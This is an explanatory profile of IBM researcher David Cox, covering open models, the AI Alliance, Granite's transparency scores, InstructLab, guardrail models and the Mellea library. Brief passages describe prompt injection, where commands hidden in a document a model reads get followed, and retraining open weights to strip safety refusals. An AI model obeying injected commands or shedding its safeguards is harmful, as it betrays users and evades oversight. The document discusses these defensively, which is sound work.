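# David Cox on open models and trustworthy AI at IBM

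## Cox's route to IBM and the founding of the AI Alliance, 2017 to 2023

David Cox is a neuroscientist and computer scientist who leads IBM's research on large language models, AI systems that learn to interpret and produce language from very large amounts of text. He is also the IBM director of a laboratory the company runs with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In talks, interviews and testimony to the US Congress, he has argued that AI models should be open, that businesses can trust only models whose makers disclose how they built them, and that law should regulate what people do with AI rather than the technology itself. IBM takes similar positions and has a financial interest in them, so it matters which statements are his, which are the company's, and when each was made.

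### From Harvard to IBM

Cox took his first degree at Harvard and his doctorate at MIT, then returned to Harvard as a professor, with appointments in computer science, in molecular and cellular biology, and at the Center for Brain Science. His lab there released open-source software well before he argued for open models. According to his IBM Research biography, *David D. Cox*, the lab started two open-source programs that AI developers came to use widely: Hyperopt, which searches for good settings for training a model, and Triton, a framework for running computations fast on graphics processors. He also co-founded several start-ups, including the medical-imaging company DeepHealth.

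In 2017 IBM committed $240 million over ten years to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, a joint lab on the MIT campus, and Cox became its first director on the IBM side. He explained the move in a 2026 interview, IBM Research's *IBM charts a new research path with MIT*. He said that industry was already coming to dominate AI while he was a professor, because of the resources the research needed, and that the lab gave him a bridge between academia and industry. He thought the imbalance had since become far worse.

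By 2023 he was also vice president in charge of building IBM's own models, the family now called Granite. In 2026 IBM and MIT widened the lab's scope to quantum computing and renamed it the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab. Cox still directs IBM's half, with Aude Oliva as his counterpart at MIT. The lab gives his other title as vice president for AI Foundations, while IBM's biography gives it as vice president for AI Models. AI Foundations is probably the current title, since IBM's biography still uses the lab's old name.

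### Weights, training data and degrees of openness

A language model is, mechanically, a very long list of numbers called weights. To train the model, a program gives it some text, has it predict what comes next, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. The program repeats this over an enormous quantity of writing.

Cox explained why this mattered on Smart Talks with IBM, a podcast that IBM pays for as advertising. (The episode is undated, but its references to ChatGPT's sudden fame and a recent IBM product launch place it in 2023.) Older AI systems needed people to label every example, and by his estimate 80 to 90 per cent of the effort of putting a system into use was spent on data. Ordinary text needs no labels, because a model's guess at the next word can be checked against the actual one, so developers could use far more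 of it. This led to what a Stanford group named the foundation model, a general model that a user can apply to a particular task by giving it a few examples.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers can use the model only with the developer's permission, as with the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT in 2023. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, even if its developer keeps everything else secret. An open-source model comes with a permissive licence and enough information about its data and training for outsiders to study and rebuild it, though people in the field disagree about how much is enough.

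The difference between open weights and open source matters for Cox's argument because some of a model's faults come from its data. His example on the podcast was a system that translated Hungarian, which has no gendered pronouns, into English and made the nurse "she" and the scientist "he". The system had learned this from its training text. Someone who has only the weights can observe such a bias but cannot search the training text for its source.

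### What Cox was saying before 2024

Cox was already talking about trust at an AI summit in Washington, according to an undated CIO Dive article. He spoke as the lab's director, so the talk took place in 2017 or later, and probably before he took charge of IBM's models, a post the article does not mention. He said that problems of trust and transparency limited the number of places where anyone could use AI. His argument was that people hold back from adopting systems they cannot see into, and it did not yet extend to releasing weights or data.

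He also complained there that very few universities had the computing power to repeat a result published by a company like IBM or Google, and he wanted government to supply it. This complicates the later case for openness. If he was right, most outsiders can't check a developer's account of how it trained a model by repeating the training, even when the developer discloses everything. They can still inspect the data and test the finished model, which is valuable but less than replication.

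On the 2023 podcast, Cox argued that a business should pick a model of the right size for its task instead of using a giant one for everything, partly because large models use so much energy. He cited a Stanford model with 2.7 billion parameters (roughly, weights) that was trained only on biomedical literature and answered questions about that literature better than some models with 100 billion. The example supports using specialised models for specialised questions, but it can't show that a small model would match larger ones on general work.

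Cox also openly acknowledged that the models of the day were unreliable. When he asked ChatGPT for his biography, it got his job right, then invented a British birth, education and several awards in the same confident tone. He proposed addressing such failures with more research and tools for auditing. He did not mention open models, which other people at IBM were advocating that year.

### The launch of the AI Alliance

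On 5 December 2023, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 50 organisations that favoured developing AI in the open. Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, listed members including Intel, Sony, Dell, the chip makers AMD and Cerebras, the start-ups Hugging Face and Stability AI, and Yale, Cornell and Dartmouth. CERN, the Linux Foundation and the US National Science Foundation also joined. The members planned to develop common ways to evaluate AI systems, fund research and collaborate on open-source models. ExecutiveGov reported that they also aimed to widen the choice of AI chips by improving the shared software for them, and to support training in AI skills around the world.

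Darío Gil, then head of IBM's research division, did most of the talking for the company. He complained to Weiss that a very small number of institutions had dominated the past year's conversation about AI, but declined to name them. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, gave a supporting statement. Press coverage of the launch does not mention Cox, and nothing connects him with the founding except his job at one of the two founding companies.

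OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were not among the founding members. O'Brien (2023) reported in *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already formed their own industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, with Microsoft. The two camps disagreed partly about safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had conceded earlier that year that there were commercial reasons to keep models closed, but he also expected AI systems to become so capable that publishing them would be too dangerous. David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, worried that people could use models already in circulation to spread disinformation before elections. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that autumn, noted the possible benefits of public weights to innovation and the specific risk that users would remove a model's safeguards.

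That risk is hard for advocates of openness to dismiss, because anyone who can retrain a model with released weights can train it to stop refusing. The replies O'Brien collected from the open side were about the closed companies' motives, which don't affect whether safeguards can be removed. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused those companies of lobbying for rules that would concentrate power in their hands. Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, called the warnings a classic case of "regulatory capture", in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage.

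In *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate*, Lazzaro (2023) reported that Sriram Raghavan, IBM's vice president for AI research, said the Alliance did not yet have a point of view on what "open" meant. He wanted a working group to sort out degrees of openness and decide what should be open in every case. Leaving the definition for later was awkward because researchers had that summer called Meta's description of its Llama 2 model as open source "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest". Lazzaro suspected Meta of changing the ideal of openness rather than meeting it.

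The evidence from the launch does not support the claim, sometimes made by critics, that the Alliance never defined "open". By mid-2026 at least one of its leaders was applying a strict definition. The AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline* reports that Anthony Annunziata, the IBM director who then chaired the Alliance, told an event in New York that open-weight models typically hide their training data and methods and so are not truly open. This is closer to the view of Llama 2's critics than to Meta's. However, members could not be held to a remark made on stage as they could to a written standard.

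### What IBM stands to gain

IBM has favoured open software before, and backed the Linux operating system early, in the 1990s. Padilla compared the closed AI companies to Microsoft in that decade, when it opposed open-source programs that could compete with Windows and Office.

The commercial logic is similar this time. IBM sells software and services that are used with models. On the 2023 podcast, Cox described its watsonx products as a set of tools for businesses, with one part offering foundation models and the means to test, run and deploy them, and another organising a company's data so that models can use it. Such a seller does well when models are cheap and easy to swap, because customers' money then goes to the tools and expertise. It does badly if one closed model is so much better than the rest that everybody has to buy it, since the model's owner can set the price and sell the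 surrounding tools as well.

In the 2026 interview, Cox forecast the first kind of market. He said that a model a tenth the size of today's large one can match it about a year later, which makes it "foolish" to compete at the top of the scale, because winning costs a great deal and the lead soon disappears. This may well be true, but IBM has an interest in its being true, which is a reason to look for evidence from outside the company. That interest doesn't by itself count against the claim, and IBM's customers share much of it, since they too would rather not depend on one supplier.

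### From coalition to Project Tapestry

The Alliance began without a settled structure. In June 2025, when it had more than 180 members, it set up two non-profit bodies (AI Alliance, 2025). One is a research and education lab under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, the section for charities. The other is a trade association under section 501(c)(6), which can campaign on policy. Annunziata was to co-chair both boards with someone from Meta, whom the announcement did not name. The Alliance described the charity as "registered" in the announcement, but in November 2026 a notice on its *Blogs* page still listed the charity's application for tax-exempt status as pending.

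Membership kept growing, reaching 195 organisations in 29 countries by February 2026, according to IBM's *AI Alliance Announces Expansion to Indonesia* (2026). In April the AI Alliance launched its most ambitious effort, Project Tapestry, with LeCun, who had left Meta, as chief science adviser. The aim is for institutions in many countries to train one large open model together while each keeps its own data. The project starts from Annunziata's objection that most of the world can download an open-weight model but very few people have a say in how it is made.

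Some 30 researchers and partners worked on the design in Paris in May, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*. Each partner receives the same base model, trains it further on its own data and machines, and sends back only the changes to the weights. Central reviewers check these changes and merge them into the base, and can later undo any single contribution. The improved base then goes out to everyone and the cycle repeats. Each partner may also keep its own version, adapted to its language, laws or industry, which nobody can take away. The partners plan to start with an existing open-weight model and build their own once they have the computing power and data.

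Even when the data stays in place, private information could leak through a model update, because weights can memorise pieces of the training data. Dean Wampler, one of the project's architects, has named this as a problem to solve. The technical site, also titled AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, leaves the safeguards for a working group to define.

The first trial ended on 1 September 2026. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models by exchanging weights alone, with BharatGen, an Indian national AI programme, and Monash University in Australia taking part. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page is candid about the results:

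- With the total amount of training held constant, merging half as often made the result about a third worse.
- The Indian site had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one, finished its data first and took in only a couple of its partner's updates.
- When a site dropped off the network, the others carried on training.
- Extra training on culturally specific material changed how a model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use.

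The first two findings together present a problem, because the method works best when partners merge often, but partners with unequal equipment, whom Tapestry exists to bring together, merge rarely. The last finding bears on the promise that models will reflect a country's own values. The trial established that exchanging weights between institutions works at small scale, but it is not yet known whether this can produce a model that rivals the best. The roadmap includes a small model trained from scratch by the end of 2026 and a full-scale attempt no earlier than summer 2027, if the money, data and computing power are available.

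Meta no longer helps to run the AI Alliance, which it co-founded, though it may still be an ordinary member. Its latest clear sign of activity was in the February 2026 announcement, in which a Meta official in Indonesia praised the partnership. In April the Alliance's *Leadership* page still had a place for Meta on both boards, each marked "To be announced". By August the Alliance no longer listed any seat for Meta, and the acknowledged attendees of the Paris workshop include neither Cox nor anyone from Meta. By late November Annunziata was also missing from the Alliance's list of leaders, without a stated reason. IBM remains involved. One of its researchers in Zurich leads the Alliance's European work, and in November the company published a design for an Indian national AI system with BharatGen and NxtGen.

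## 2024: what Cox counts as an open model, and how Granite measures up

By July 2024, open models had become Cox's main subject. That month he spoke at VB Transform, a conference on business uses of AI run by the news site VentureBeat, and explained what he thought most "open" models lacked. Two months earlier, IBM had begun releasing Granite models for anyone to download, so he also had a product to promote.

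### The VB Transform talk

Cox observed that openness comes in degrees, and that the companies, universities and even governments releasing models could mean different things by "open." According to VentureBeat, he compared some of these models to a binary, the compiled form of a program, which a computer can run but a person can't easily read. Whoever downloads one gets "a sort of bag of numbers" without knowing how the developer produced it, and may be unable to reproduce it. He thought this mattered most to businesses in regulated industries, which need to know what is in a model, but many developers won't tell them.

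The comparison with a compiled program slightly understates what people can do with open weights. A compiled program is hard to alter, but anyone with modest equipment can train a downloaded model further and change how it behaves. The comparison still holds for the point Cox cared about, because the weights don't show what data the model was trained on.

He then asked that open models be developed like successful open-source software, which takes more than disclosing their training data. Such software has frequent updates, a release schedule, regular security fixes and contributions from outsiders, and each version differs only a little from the last. Open models mostly had none of this, and he complained that some developers release a model and never come back to it.

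This test is also harder for a model to pass than for a program. A programmer can fix one line and leave the rest alone, but further training changes many weights at once and can damage abilities nobody meant to change. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and any scheme for outside contributions has to deal with it.

Cox's last step concerned private data. Language models would soon contain nearly all public information, he said, but almost nothing of what individual companies know. He advised a business to pick an open base model it trusted, add its own knowledge, and deploy the result. The usual way to add knowledge is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and attaches them to the user's question. Cox thought this fell short and proposed training the knowledge into the model.

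### How InstructLab works

Cox proposed InstructLab, a project of IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, as a way both to take contributions from outsiders and to add a company's knowledge to a model. *LAB* (Sudalairaj, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2024) describes the method it uses, which Cox helped develop. Developers normally teach a base model to follow instructions by training it on examples that people write, which is expensive, or on examples from a stronger model such as GPT-4, whose owner's terms typically forbid using it to improve other models. LAB gets the examples from a model with open weights instead.

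Suppose a bank wants a model to know its lending policy:

1. An employee opens the taxonomy, a tree with branches for knowledge, for foundational skills such as mathematics and coding, and for tasks that combine the two. Under finance, she adds the policy document and a few sample questions with answers, such as whether a self-employed applicant with one year of accounts can get a mortgage.
2. A second model, the teacher, takes the document and the samples and generates many more questions and answers. It works from the document, so it need not have met the policy before.
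3. The teacher then checks whether the document supports each answer, and the software discards the failures.
4. The bank trains its own model on what remains, starting with short answers and moving on to long ones.
5. If the bank also wants letters to rejected applicants, the employee adds one to three examples of those. The teacher generates more and grades them from 1 to 3, and the software drops the bad ones. The model trains on the letters last, with the earlier material mixed back in so that it doesn't forget the policy.

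Cox said that the whole cycle could take a day, against roughly a year for a conventional new release.

The team tested the method by generating 1.2 million examples, with Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral as the teacher, and training two models on them. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of ten, the model built on Mistral 7B scored 7.66, compared with 7.34 for the best earlier model with the same base. The model built on Llama 2 13B scored 7.23, compared with 7.20 for its closest equivalent. The team had also used MT-Bench during training to choose which saved version of each model to keep, which probably inflated both scores. On school mathematics problems, which were not used for this selection, the Mistral-based model beat its two rivals. The Llama-based model solved 40 per cent, fewer than the 44 and 48 per cent solved by two models trained with GPT-4's help.

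These are good results for a cheap method, but they don't test what Cox was recommending to businesses. The paper's benchmarks all measure general conversation, knowledge or reasoning, not whether a model has learned the contents of a private document. Looking documents up also makes something like a lending policy easier to update. When the policy changes, the bank replaces one file, whereas a bank that relied on training has to retrain the model and check that it no longer follows the old rule.

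Mixtral is also an awkward choice of teacher. Mistral has not published the model's training data, so by Cox's own standard it is a bag of numbers, and it evaluates its own output.

IBM now seems to rely on tools other than InstructLab for Granite. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, published after the December 2025 index results, credits a toolkit called DiGiT with generating Granite's synthetic training data and does not mention InstructLab. The InstructLab project may still be active, but Granite's makers were no longer presenting it as central to their work.

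### Granite since May 2024

The models IBM released in May 2024 were for writing computer code, and their Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell them. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) recorded in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that IBM's main Granite language model, with 13 billion parameters, was still closed that month and available to customers only through an online service. When Cox held up Granite as an example in July, the example was mainly the code models.

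The general models followed that autumn with Granite 3.0, in sizes of 2 and 8 billion parameters. IBM listed its later releases in the *IBM Transparency Report*, its 2025 answers to questions from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Version 3.1, released in December 2024, could handle much longer documents. Version 3.2 added reasoning that users can switch on and read in February 2025, and 3.3 improved mathematics that April. For Granite 4.0, also under Apache 2.0, IBM described versions with 7 and 30 billion parameters that use only about 1 and 6 billion at a time, respectively, which makes them cheaper to run. The series had reached Granite 4.2 by August 2026.

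This is close to the release schedule Cox had asked for. IBM changes the first version number only when the design changes, and it gives customers at least 90 days' notice before retiring a model from its own service. Outside contribution is less developed. The channels IBM described to Stanford let people report problems and request features, but not add to the model.

IBM is unusually specific about data. The largest public sources for Granite are two collections of web text, FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline, along with IBM's own web crawl and two collections of code. IBM also licenses material from four suppliers, including the engineering association IEEE. Its software then does the following:

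- removes code without a permissive licence, and anything from a blocklist of sites known for pirated or harmful content;
- extracts the text, identifies its language and deletes duplicates;
- filters out malware, hate speech, abuse and profanity;
- scores what is left for quality, rejecting, for example, pages that consist almost entirely of bullet points.

IBM has published most of the tools for this. Petros Zerfos, who leads the data engineering team, told IBM Research that the team also tracks the exact documents used in training and keeps a record of most of what it discards. Someone would need records like these to trace a bias like the one in Cox's Hungarian example to its source.

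IBM does not distribute the training data, however, citing the licences on some of it. Outside IBM proper, only staff at Red Hat and Schellman, which audited IBM for a certificate in AI management, have direct access. Anyone can download the public datasets from the locations IBM lists, but some of the datasets IBM curated itself are unavailable. Cox's claim at VB Transform, "We release fully everything that's in the model", was therefore too strong, though IBM does publish a detailed list of the datasets and much of the method used to build the model.

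IBM Research writes that the Granite team avoided copyrighted content, but this can't be literally true of a model trained on FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline. Both datasets come from general crawls of the web, where most pages are under copyright. IBM protects customers against copyright claims if they use Granite through its watsonx service, but not if they download the same model for free. A business worried about the data therefore gets stronger assurance from a contract with IBM than from the model's openness.

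### Does Granite meet the open-source definition?

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires the weights and the complete code for training and running the system, both on open terms. It also requires enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, including a list of all data that others can obtain and a description of any they can't.

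The definition does not require developers to release the data itself. Some open-source advocates objected that nobody can properly study a model without it. Meta also objected, denying that there was any single definition of open-source AI. Its Llama models fail the definition because their licence restricts who may use them and for what. Cox's position is closer to that of the advocates. In a later essay he dismissed models with secret training data and limits on commercial use as not actually open.

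Granite's weights clearly meet the OSI's definition, because Apache 2.0 is a licence the OSI accepts. Stanford's graders gave IBM a point for an item based on two of the OSI's data criteria, which call for lists of public data and of data available from third parties. The graders required nothing for datasets IBM had made itself, which the OSI also wants developers to describe. The code is the most doubtful part, because the OSI asks for the complete code and IBM released what it calls an open-sourced version of its pretraining code. The graders accepted that version as "representative", since their rules don't require it to match the code IBM uses internally. Granite therefore comes close to the definition without clearly meeting it.

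IBM does not appear to have sought the OSI's label. A post on the OSI's forum, *IBM's Granite and contributions to LF AI & Data*, noted that the material on Granite 4.0's openness called the model a "Class III Open Model" and did not mention the OSI definition. Cox was right that openness comes in degrees. Class III is the lowest of three grades in a framework from the Linux Foundation's AI group, and the highest requires releasing the training data.

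### IBM's scores in the transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes from researchers at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and other universities. They ask 100 questions about each company and its main model, and award one point for each sufficient answer. In the 2025 edition, 34 questions cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and labour, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use after release. For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information. Since 2024 they have asked companies to submit answers, which the companies can improve after seeing a provisional score.

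| Edition | Companies scored | Average | IBM's score | IBM's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | not included | none |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 64 | 4th |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 1st |

In 2024 the developers of StarCoder, an open model for code, came first in the index with 85. CIO Dive reported that AI21 Labs and Aleph Alpha also finished ahead of IBM, which placed above Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The 2024 edition was still the latest when Cox told a Senate subcommittee in July 2025 that IBM's models topped the rankings among their peers. That was true if "peers" meant the largest technology companies, but not for the index as a whole.

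The figures in his later essay, *Open Source Wins*, are better supported. He gave IBM's score as 95 per cent, 23 points ahead of second place. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) confirm the 95, the highest score in any edition, and report that IBM answered six questions that no other company did. They give an average of 78 for the top three companies and a score of 66 for AI21 Labs. That puts Writer, the other company in the top three, between 72 and 74, which is consistent with a 23-point lead.

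The rise from 64 to 95 is a less reliable measure of progress, because the researchers rewrote the questions in between. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024) shows that IBM received no points that year for the copyright status, licence status and personal information in its data, and the new list has no separate question on any of them. But the new questions were not easier overall, since most companies that took part in both years did worse. Only IBM and Writer improved significantly.

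Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own answers scored considerably higher than those whose answers the researchers had to compile. IBM prepared its own, but so did Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which all scored far lower, so this can't explain all of IBM's lead.

The index is the best support for Cox's "bag of numbers" complaint. Among companies with open weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 in 2025, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. The index also complicates his case for openness. Writer came second without releasing the weights of its main model, so a business that only wants to know how a developer made a model doesn't necessarily need an open one.

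### The lost points, and what the index leaves out

IBM lost five points in 2025. It gave no usage figures by country, did not name its biggest business users, and published no statistics on how often it enforces its usage rules. It also provided no way to repeat its tests of safety training, because it had not measured the model's risks before that training.

The fifth omission, and the one that matters most to a buyer, is that IBM had not measured how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to report Granite's abilities. A model trained on the test questions can score well without being able to do the task, so overlap makes benchmark results hard to trust. No other company earned this point either. IBM promised to measure the overlap for Granite 4.

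IBM earned many of its points by disclosing that it does not do something. For example, it got one point for stating that it has no way to detect text generated by Granite, and another for stating that it does not work with governments on testing its released models. This is a fair way to score candour, but a company that did both and said so could get the same mark.

The researchers also grade answers without auditing them. IBM received three points for stating that it had acquired no new data from human workers. Yet IBM Research says it hired one firm to collect additional safety data and another to supply examples written by people. Both accounts could be true if that material went only into add-ons or later models, but IBM does not explain the discrepancy.

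Another answer seems inconsistent. IBM reported training Granite 3.0 8B for 120 days on 768 chips, using 832,102 chip-hours, but that many chips running continuously would reach the total in about 45 days. Perhaps the run had long pauses, or used fewer chips for much of the time. IBM still received the point for this answer. But outsiders can do this calculation only because IBM published the numbers, which is a good argument for disclosure.

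The scores also do not measure safety. IBM earned a point for disclosing that it will not release a model that averages below 0.8 on AttaQ, its own test for harmful responses. Granite 3.0 8B scored between 0.81 and 0.87 in the test's seven categories. The graders did not have to decide whether 0.8 is high enough, or whether such a test covers the risks that matter.

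## From March 2025: AI as software rather than artificial general intelligence

In March 2025 Cox gave two interviews at HumanX, an AI conference in Las Vegas, in which he moved from how developers should release models to what they should try to build. In Tech Brew's *Why IBM is focused on small language models*, he said companies were pursuing two different goals. Some wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Others, including IBM, wanted to write business software that could finally use a company's text and images. He gave the full argument to Ian Krietzberg in The Deep View's podcast episode *Tools, not gods*, released on 1 April 2025.

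### The case against aiming for AGI

Developers building software for a task can specify how well it has to work and which errors are tolerable. Cox argued that nobody can do this for AGI, because the term has no agreed definition. He asked what the spec would be for a "Digital God", and argued that nobody could tell when AGI was finished.

This is a good reason not to make AGI the target of an engineering project, but a weaker reason to think that nobody will build it, since developers can keep adding abilities they know how to measure. Language models became fairly general by training to predict the next word, without a specification for generality.

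Cox described ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist by turning whatever a person typed into a question. If someone wrote that their brother was mad at them, it asked why he was. Some people thought its developers had solved intelligence, then got used to it and decided that was ridiculous. Cox said people can't easily tell whether modern models are equally empty, because they expect the abilities that make up intelligence to come together and assume that fluent prose has sound facts and reasoning behind it.

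Cox worried that people who believe a model is superintelligent lower their defences exactly where it is likely to be wrong. He offered no measurements, but the confident, false biography he once got from ChatGPT is a fair illustration. He also disliked developers' habit of programming AI agents by giving them a character to play. One developer had promised a model a million dollars for succeeding. Another had added the dying android's speech from *Blade Runner* to a prompt so that the agent would pass on its information carefully. Cox conceded that such tricks might work because the models are trained on so much human text, but as a former computer science professor he didn't love the idea.

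Cox wanted tools that people can check, control and limit to a task, rather than "an independent entity with its own goals". That phrase conflates a system's generality with its pursuit of goals. A system could be very general and have no goals beyond the user's request, and a fairly narrow agent could very persistently pursue a badly worded goal. Cox partly acknowledged this when he said that wanting a very flexible intelligence was not a fringe idea, as long as its builders had a clearer picture of what it was for.

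Cox expected AI to be transformative, and imagined people becoming ten times as capable with it. He also wasn't arguing that machines can't think. As a neuroscientist, he had seen neural networks look more like a brain with each new generation, and he thought this comparison went deeper than older comparisons of the brain to hydraulics and steam engines.

He returned to the subject in January 2026 on The Neuron's podcast episode *Why IBM Wants AI to Be Boring* (2026). The accompanying newsletter, The Neuron's *IBM asks why we even need AGI (they have a solution)*, quotes him as saying of AGI that "for most things we just don't need it". He wanted humanity to stay at the centre, and hoped that AI would become as dull and dependable as electricity. He responded to the promise that AGI would be like having 200 PhDs at one's disposal by saying that he already had 200 working for him, and that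 this caused more problems than it solved. They presumably solve some problems too, but he was right that intelligent help needs directing and checking.

### Guardrail models

One safeguard Cox mentioned at HumanX was the guardrail model, which checks whether another model's inputs or outputs break a rule. IBM's guardrail models, called Granite Guardian, give a yes-or-no result when checking for harmful content, attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, and answers that the supplied documents don't support.

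IBM gives an example about *Eat*, an Andy Warhol film that Jonas Mekas first showed on 16 July 1964. A model has a document containing that date but answers that Mekas showed the film on 24 December 1922, the day Mekas was born. The guardrail model compares the answer with the document and flags the wrong date. In another example, a model requests a video's comments from a piece of software but invents the name of one of the inputs. The guardrail model flags that too, before the faulty request can do anything.

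Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built GuardBench, an independent test of such models, from 40 datasets. According to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, the four best Granite Guardian models scored 85 or 86 per cent in 2025, while models from Nvidia and Meta scored between 76 and 82.

A filter that good is useful, but it still misses a lot. Ollama (2026) lists a balanced accuracy of about 76 per cent for the version IBM released that April when judging whether documents support an answer. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on good and bad cases, so a coin toss would score 50. The new version did slightly worse than the previous one on unfamiliar safety tests. IBM also warns that deliberate attacks can fool these models. It trained and tested them only in English, although they did well on GuardBench's other languages.

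### How Mellea works

Guardrail models don't change the prompt, which Cox's group thinks is much of the problem. Its alternative is "generative computing", in which a developer writes a program that calls a model for particular steps, instead of asking for everything in one long message. Generative Computing's *Back to Basics* (2025) describes two faults of prompts. Even the largest models of that year dropped or muddled instructions when a prompt contained many. Prompts also have no firm boundary between instructions and data, so a model may follow a command that someone has hidden in a document it was only meant to read, which is called prompt injection.

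Mellea is the group's software library for writing such programs. A newsletter from the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab credits it to Cox and his team, including Nathan Fulton and Hendrik Strobelt. The library's download page, PyPI's *Mellea*, gives a simple example of a program that needs an email inviting interns to the office party. The email has to be formal and open with "Dear interns".

With a single prompt, the developer puts both conditions in the request, and the program uses the result without checking it, even if the email opens with "Hi everyone!" With Mellea, the developer lists the conditions separately and allows up to three tries. The model writes a draft, and a checker tests it against each condition. If the draft fails, the library requests another and can include what was wrong. If the third draft also fails, the program can detect this and reject the draft or send it to a person.

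The value of this depends on the checker. One line of ordinary code can establish for certain whether an email starts with "Dear interns", but formality is a matter of judgement, so checking it takes another model call, which may be wrong. The published example uses a model for both checks. Fulton's example of a legal brief is closer to what a business would care about, because a program can look up each case the model cites and throw out any that don't exist.

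Errors accumulate over long tasks, which is why the team takes this approach. Mellea's *Generative Programming* gives the example of five model calls in a row, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right. All five are right only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). With three tries at each step and a perfect checker, this rises to 99.5 per cent, provided the tries are independent.

According to the same documentation, the chance of success approaches certainty as the number of tries goes up, but this isn't true with an imperfect checker. Suppose the checker correctly judges 84 per cent of good drafts and 84 per cent of bad ones, and the program keeps trying until the checker accepts a draft. About 2 per cent of accepted drafts will be bad, and the five-step chain will work about 90 per cent of the time. That is far better than 59 per cent, but allowing more retries won't improve it.

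The 84 per cent is IBM's own figure. IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* reports a test of whether its 3-billion-parameter Granite 4.1 model could tell if a response met a list of requirements. The model's balanced accuracy was 51 per cent with a written prompt and 84 per cent with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for this one job. The gain is big, but 51 per cent is so close to chance that the prompted model was hardly checking at all. The test also compared only two ways of using one small model. It didn't measure what a business would want to know, which is how a finished Mellea program compares with a good prompt to a large model.

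Adapters used to be slow to switch on in the middle of a task. A model stores its calculations on the text so far, and an ordinary adapter makes it redo them all. Cox co-authored *Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method that avoids this. The adapter affects only text that comes after it is switched on, so the stored calculations remain usable and a program can check its work often without long delays.

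In his May 2026 interview with IBM Research, Cox said that developers had given up several principles of software when they moved to language models, including consistency and formal guarantees, and that he wanted to bring some of that discipline back. Mellea restores part of it. It can force a model's answer into a fixed format, such as "positive" or "negative", so that the rest of the program never has to handle free text. But the model can still choose the wrong answer, and using another model to check its work gives only a probabilistic judgment. IBM's claim that its tools turn text generation into a "reliable, deterministic programming function" is therefore true only of the output's format. Prompt injection also remains possible, because checking the output doesn't separate instructions from data in the input.

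### Is a model ten times smaller as good a year later?

Fulton told IBM Research that the aim was to "do big model things with small models", and said openly that IBM gains if models become a commodity. Cox predicts they will, based on his May 2026 claim of a tenfold reduction in model size in about a year, for example from 70 billion parameters to 7 billion.

If the size needed for a given ability halves every *T* months, a tenfold reduction in a year means 2^(12/*T*) = 10, so *T* = 12 / log₂10 = 12 / 3.32, or about 3.6 months.

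The best-known measurement, capability density, is very close to this. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a model's effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a model from a fixed reference family would need to get the same scores. A 2-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model therefore has a density of 3.

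To find effective sizes, the team trained small reference models and worked out how prediction error fell as model size increased. It then used well-trained open models to relate prediction error to scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Across 29 open models, the highest density at any given time doubled about every 3.3 months. That is roughly a 12-fold increase in a year, so Cox's figure is slightly more conservative. For example, a 2.4-billion-parameter model released in February 2024 matched Mistral 7B, which had come out four months earlier.

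This result warrants caution. The reference models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the effective sizes of larger models are extrapolations. Newer models would also look denser than they are if they had seen more of the test questions in training. The researchers have a stake in small models, since several work for ModelBest, and Tsinghua University says the team has released its own line of them. They acknowledge that the rate depends on the choice of tests and reference models.

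Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracked the best open model that would run on a MacBook Pro. The best model's score on a general index rose from 10 to 47 in two years, doubling every 10.7 months. This figure measures how scores rise on similar hardware, while the 3.6-month estimate measures how far a model can shrink at the same score, so the two don't conflict. The results do confirm that small models are improving fast.

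IBM's own models have not kept up with the rule. IBM says that its 30-billion-parameter Granite 4.1, from spring 2026, competes with Llama 3.3 70B on business tasks. Meta released the Llama model in December 2024, and at Cox's rate a model with 3 or 4 billion parameters should have matched it by spring 2026. The trend describes the densest models at any given time, so one family can lag behind without refuting it. But customers can't assume that the small model they pick will follow the trend.

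A more basic limit is that the trend doesn't seem to apply to knowledge. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked models 1,400 questions, at seven levels of obscurity, about facts a model has to have stored because it can't work them out, such as the year a museum opened. Even if a model can guess the era, the exact year takes about nine bits to store, and by earlier estimates a model can store only two to four bits per parameter.

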